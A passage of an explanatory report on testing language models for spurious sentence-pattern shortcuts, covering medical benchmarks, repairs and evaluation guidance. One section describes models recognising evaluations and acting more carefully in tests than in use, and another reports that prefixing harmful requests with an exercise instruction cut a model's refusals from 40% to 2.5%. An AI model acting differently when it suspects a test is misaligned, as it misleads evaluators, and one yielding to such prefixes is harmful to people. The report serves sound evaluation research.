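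Questions at the other extreme describe situations that hardly ever occur. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar medical pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which usually suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain and so cannot have such a bleed. Another involves measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb.

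The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five doctors averaged 66%, so the doctors also made mistakes, though fewer. DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, and the other models date from 2024 or earlier.

The size of a failure in a test can be a poor guide to its importance in use. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 fits the kind of exception Kim and colleagues described. A model that fails on 48% of these exceptions would then make about 5 errors per 100,000 patients. If nearly every patient mentions something irrelevant, a model that loses 9.4 points to irrelevant remarks would make about 9,400 errors because of them. The second problem would cause nearly two thousand times as many errors, even though the drop in the test score is much smaller.

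Rare cases can still matter when an error would be fatal and the doctor is relying on the model to detect what is unusual. A failure on the patient with no brain may also come from a general flaw, such as ignoring a decisive detail, that causes errors in more ordinary cases. To find out, a tester would have to write questions about common exceptions, for example a patient whose usual medicine is unsafe because of a recorded allergy.

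### From exam questions to patients

Few studies compare test scores with results on real patients' records. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) did this for MedQA in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They matched each exam question to 10 cases in a hospital's records where a doctor had recorded the same diagnosis or drug, then measured how often a model that got the question right also got the matching cases right.

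The last column here is calculated from the published figures, assuming that the overall accuracy covers all of the matched cases:

| Model | Exam accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | Real cases, exam question right | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
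| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer in the exam does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, and for GPT-4 it predicted almost nothing. But for the two MedLlama models, the calculated difference in success on real cases between right and wrong exam answers is large, so the exam questions did measure something relevant to patients. The questions were much less useful for ranking the models, because exam accuracy and accuracy on real cases were practically uncorrelated across the seven models with published results.

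The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may be unrelated to medical knowledge. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also present very different problems. The real notes contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision, so distraction may explain part of the drop in score.

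Real patients also leave out relevant facts. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes research in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. A question that supplies every relevant fact can't test for this weakness, even if the tester rewords it.

Newer models do very well on unaltered exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% in a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the test as 500 MedQA questions. But on open-ended medical conversations, GPT-5.2 led with 88.0% and Gemini scored 79.3%. The exam is now so easy for the best models that it can barely separate them, and its ranking did not carry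 over to conversations.

Altered questions still cause failures in capable models. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes an automated system that changes cases a model handled correctly until the model makes a mistake, for example by adding a distracting story. The system found a lack of robustness in every model tested. But because the system starts only from cases the model got right, the score can only go down. A model that handles a case correctly nine times out of ten will fail one time in ten on a second attempt, even if the change has no effect. A fair comparison would also rerun the unaltered cases.

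UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) similarly reports that advanced models fall short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine. Such a result may be a good reason for a hospital to keep a doctor in charge, but it doesn't show that shortcuts caused the failures. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same models' reliance on a particular shortcut and then check whether the models that rely on it most make more errors with patients whose cases don't fit the correlation, which none of these studies does.

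### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A model that fails a well-controlled test relies on the incorrect correlation for at least some inputs. If a model passes, its answers to the test items showed no sign of this reliance, but it may still rely on the correlation for other kinds of input, or on another correlation that the testers did not list.

Failing a test can be stronger evidence about a model than passing it. Suppose that half of all models rely on a certain shortcut, and that a test flags 60% of those that do and 5% of those that don't. Out of 200 models, it flags 60 of the 100 that rely on the shortcut and 5 of the other 100, so a model that fails has a 92% chance of relying on it. Of the 135 models that pass, 40 rely on the shortcut, so a model that passes still has a 30% chance of doing so.

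This advantage is much smaller if the test lacks controls. If the items are so hard that the test also flags 40% of the models that don't take the shortcut, a failure raises the chance that a model takes it only from 50% to 60%. The drops that Bedi and colleagues found are closer to this situation, because a model can lose marks on the "none" version for several reasons.

A failure can be strong evidence that a model relies on a shortcut but matter little in practice. For example, few people will ever type "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" into a travel assistant. To find out whether the shortcut matters to users, a tester can ask clear questions that have the same template but a different answer, such as "When was Paris founded?" If the model replies "France", ordinary users will encounter the fault.

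### When a model recognises the test

Another drawback of nonsense questions is that they look like test questions. Models have sometimes written in their reasoning that a prompt appears to be part of an evaluation. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use may be more careful in tests, in which case its score will overstate its reliability in use.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of nonsense items as tests, and declines to answer 95% of those and 50% of the rest. It will score 86% on the test, but in use, where nothing looks like a test, it will decline only 50% of meaningless questions. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the 86% figure more precise.

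A test's multiple-choice format can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions on the medical exams, the three models they examined typically scored 40% to 50%, where guessing would give 25%. The models were using something about the options, perhaps their wording or how they related to one another. A patient who describes a symptom in their own words gives the model no options, so those clues are absent.

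Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. The model might treat "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as a word puzzle and try to solve it, although it would have asked a real user to rephrase. Or it might assume that an exam question always has an answer, and guess when it would otherwise have asked for the missing scan.

A tester can look for these effects by presenting each item both as a bare test question and in a realistic conversation, with a few ordinary messages before it and spelling typical of users. The instructions about declining have to be the same in both settings. If the model declines 90% of items as bare questions and 60% in conversation, the test score is a poor predictor of its behaviour with users. Equal scores are less conclusive, because the model may have detected a test in both settings, or the conversation may have changed the difficulty.

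Clear questions that happen to break the correlation are harder to recognise as tests, because people really do ask questions like "When was Paris founded?" A developer who has sampled real questions to estimate how common exceptions are will already have examples. The developer can use these as test items once someone has removed any personal details and recorded the right answers.

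## Repairing a failure and deciding on release

Before running the test, a developer should decide what result would be good enough, because anyone who already knows the score can easily find reasons to accept it. Researchers call this preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats it as best practice. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

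The plan also has to state which use of the model it covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a model with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer customers' messages without staff. In the training data, nearly every message with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags as "Where is my parcel?" is about a delivery. "Where is my refund?" also has that sequence, so a model that relies on it would reply with a delivery date.

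From past messages, the retailer estimates that 2% of all messages are exceptions like the one about the refund. It is willing to accept wrong replies caused by the shortcut in 0.1% of messages, or 1,000 per million. The shortcut may therefore cause errors on at most 5% of the exceptions, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%. The retailer writes down what it will do in each case:

| 95% interval for the share of exceptions the shortcut makes wrong | Action |
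|---|---|
| Entirely below 5% | Release |
| Includes 5% | Test more questions before deciding |
| Entirely above 5%, upper end below 20% | Add a check or retrain |
| Entirely above 5%, upper end 20% or more | Let the model only draft replies for staff, and retrain |

It then tests 600 exceptions, each worded once in a template linked to deliveries and once neutrally, as in "I'm still waiting for my refund." The model gets 60 wrong only in the linked template, 6 wrong only in the neutral wording and 6 wrong in both. The shortcut therefore accounts for errors on an estimated (60 − 6)/600, or 9%, of the exceptions. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4% to 11.6%, so the plan calls for a check or retraining.

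Because the errors are predictable, the retailer could have the model send the question "Is this about a delivery?" whenever a message fits a linked template. But if 20% of all messages fit one, customers would get this question 200,000 times per million messages, to prevent at most 1,800 wrong replies. The retailer might reasonably prefer to retrain the model.

For harmful requests, a developer should set the refusal threshold for the worst template found, not for the average, because the people who send these requests can choose the template. Shaib and colleagues sent OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and it refused 40% of them. When they put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request, it refused only 2.5%. A nonsense version of the instruction with the same tags lowered the refusal rate only to 21.5%, so the words mattered as well as the template.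 An instruction from a set of mathematics problems raised the refusal rate to 48%.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most obvious repair is to vary the sentences in the training data. Shaib and colleagues call for more varied templates within each domain, but they did not test whether this removes the shortcut.

Rewording alone would probably not be enough. In the earlier invented dataset of 3,000 prompts, 540 of the 600 prompts with the template were about geography. Rewriting half of those 540 in other templates would leave 330 prompts with the template, and the share about geography would fall only from 90% to 82%. Adding 480 prompts from other domains that use the template instead would lower the share to 50%. The retailer should therefore add messages like "Where is my refund?" as well as rewording the ones about parcels.

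Researchers have tested three other repairs. Román Jaimes added counterfactual examples, training examples edited so that a different answer becomes right. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of training examples that teach shortcuts. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) left the model unchanged and adjusted its answers as it produced them.

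| Repair | Setting | Gain | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples (Román Jaimes) | ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on SNLI | Original and edited version both right: 63.5% → 81.0% | 89.4% → 84.1%, or 88.4% with original data mixed in |
| Down-weighting (Cao and colleagues) | A model with 3.2 million parameters, on three artificial tasks | Right where the shortcut misleads: 19.4% → 87.9% | 68.8% → 92.5% |
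| Steering (Sakib and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, on hospital discharge summaries | Diagnoses that change with the patient's stated gender: 25.1% → 21.5% | Corrects 17.7% of errors, spoils 1.3% of right answers |

Román Jaimes made the counterfactual examples by having GPT-5-mini edit the premise of each pair and leave the hypothesis, with its giveaway words, unchanged. In one pair, the premise described two boys jumping on a trampoline, and adding "inside" to it changed the hypothesis "The boys are outside" from true to false. Two models had to approve each edit. Mixing in an equal number of original examples, newly drawn for each pass through the data, avoided most of the loss in ordinary accuracy without reducing the gain.

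The down-weighting method, SART, calculates each example's gradient during training, which shows how the example would change the model's weights. It compares this gradient with the gradient from a separate set of examples that contains no shortcut. An example receives a high score *S* if the two gradients point in different directions, or if most of its gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. Its weight in training is e^(−3*S*), so a score of 0.5 reduces its influence to 22%. SART also removes part of the gradient of high-scoring examples.

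The gain is the largest of the three, but the setting was unusually easy. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but the labels of 70% of the training examples depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

SART also needs 500 examples without the shortcut, and a developer who has those could train on them directly. Cao and colleagues compared SART with eleven other methods, but not with training on those examples. Their search over settings lists 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings that gave 87.9% in the main result. Further tests are needed before expecting a gain of this size in a large language model.

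Sakib and colleagues' steering method measures how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer. If an early layer and the last layer favour the same answer, and the preference is clearly stronger at the last layer, the method reinforces that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes the model towards "no". If the two layers disagree, it leaves the answer unchanged. The developer does not need to know which feature the model is wrongly relying on.

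The net gain was 201 right answers in roughly 17,000. For high blood pressure, the share of diagnoses that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but for two of the 16 diseases it rose by more than 3 points. Rewording the prompt alone had about as much effect as steering, lowering the overall share from 25.1% to 21.2%. Together they lowered it to 16.1%. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it could help a model that sorts messages but not one that writes clinical summaries.

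### When a repair teaches the test

A model can improve on a shortcut test by learning the test's own patterns. This could have happened in Román Jaimes's study. The training examples covered the 20 word pairs most strongly linked to each label, the test examples covered the top 10 from the same kind of ranking, and GPT-5-mini edited both sets. None of the edited sentence pairs was neutral, so a model that recognised GPT-5-mini's style could rule out one of the three labels without comparing the sentences. The study doesn't show that ELECTRA-Small did this, but its test could not have detected it. The study also didn't check any other correlation, such as word overlap.

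Suppose the retailer retrains its model on messages like "Where is my refund?" and then tests it on several kinds of question (again with invented numbers):

| Questions | Errors caused by the shortcut, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and words used in the repair | 9% | 1% |
| Same templates, new words ("Where is my reimbursement?") | 9% | 3% |
| Same templates, new subject ("Where is my password?") | 9% | 6% |
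| New templates linked to deliveries ("Has my refund arrived?") | 9% | 8% |
| A different correlation, between capital letters and complaints | 4% | 7% |

If the retailer saw only the top row, it would release the model. The other rows show that the model has mostly learned a list of exceptions. It still answers "Has my refund arrived?" as if the question were about a parcel. It may also rely more on capital letters than it did before, but the retailer would need to test it on enough questions to rule out chance.

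To fill in the lower rows, the retailer has to keep whole templates, lists of substitute words and subjects out of the repair, and choose a second correlation that the repair doesn't touch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and saving the rest for the final result. In a shortcut test, the developer should split the items by template. A random split by question would put every template in both parts, the same flaw that lets a model relying on shortcuts pass held-out tests.

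A held-back set also loses value with use. If the retailer sees the 8%, retrains and tests on the same questions again, it has begun to adjust the model to those questions too. It is safer to prepare several sets, give them to someone outside the repair team, and use a new one for each release decision.

### Why the test has to be repeated

Published test items become less useful for a similar reason. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has appeared in a research paper and in news reports, so future models may learn from their training data how to respond to it. New items of the same kind also lose some of their value, because a model trained on a test's format may score higher than it would on an unfamiliar format. A developer can publish the method and a few examples and keep the other items private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind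 Test*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, but it begins with models that process images as well as text.

A model that has passed can also learn a new shortcut in fine-tuning. Shaib and colleagues' OLMo-2 models had already trained on trillions of words before fine-tuning made their answers depend on the template. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own messages, many of them probably worded similarly, could create a shortcut that the original developer's test could not have found.

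Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model, as the discharge summaries show. The company that runs the model can also alter its behaviour, for example by compressing the weights to save memory. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test whenever the model version, the prompt or the provider changes. A small set of questions is enough for minor changes, as long as the developer runs the full test after a bad result.

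### What official guidance asks for

NIST released its voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations on 30 January 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The guide asks evaluators to document how they will use the results and whether a benchmark measures the property of interest directly or by proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). By that standard, nonsense questions are a proxy for the retailer's problem, while real questions about refunds measure it almost directly.

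The draft focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. The Princeton University researchers asked NIST to have evaluators also report how rewording the instructions changes the results. In their tests of 14 models, AI agents often coped with technical faults such as time-outs but failed when the same request was worded differently.

The International Network's guidance covers how to choose and run existing tests, but not how to build a new test or interpret the results, which are what a developer most needs to know for a shortcut test. NIST addressed how to build tests in August 2026 with another draft, a four-stage method for organisations that build their own evaluations, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

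The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter, but its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The drafters expected that chapter to affect 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, and following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

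Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must define in advance which systemic risks they would accept. They run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and a full assessment before release. An appendix requires the model evaluations in that assessment to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that their conclusions follow from the test and hold outside it. The evaluations must also match the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

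These requirements would apply to a shortcut test that a company used as evidence about a systemic risk, for example to show that rewording a dangerous request doesn't get past the model's refusals. They would not cover a retailer's model that confuses refunds with parcels. None of this guidance appears to require a test for spurious correlations or give a threshold for one.

Major developers usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on a new model and the risks they found. No recent system card appears to report a test for links between sentence patterns and subject matter. Some developers may run such tests without publishing the results, but a company that buys access to a model can't assume that its developer did. The company should run the test itself, with its own prompt and its customers' questions.
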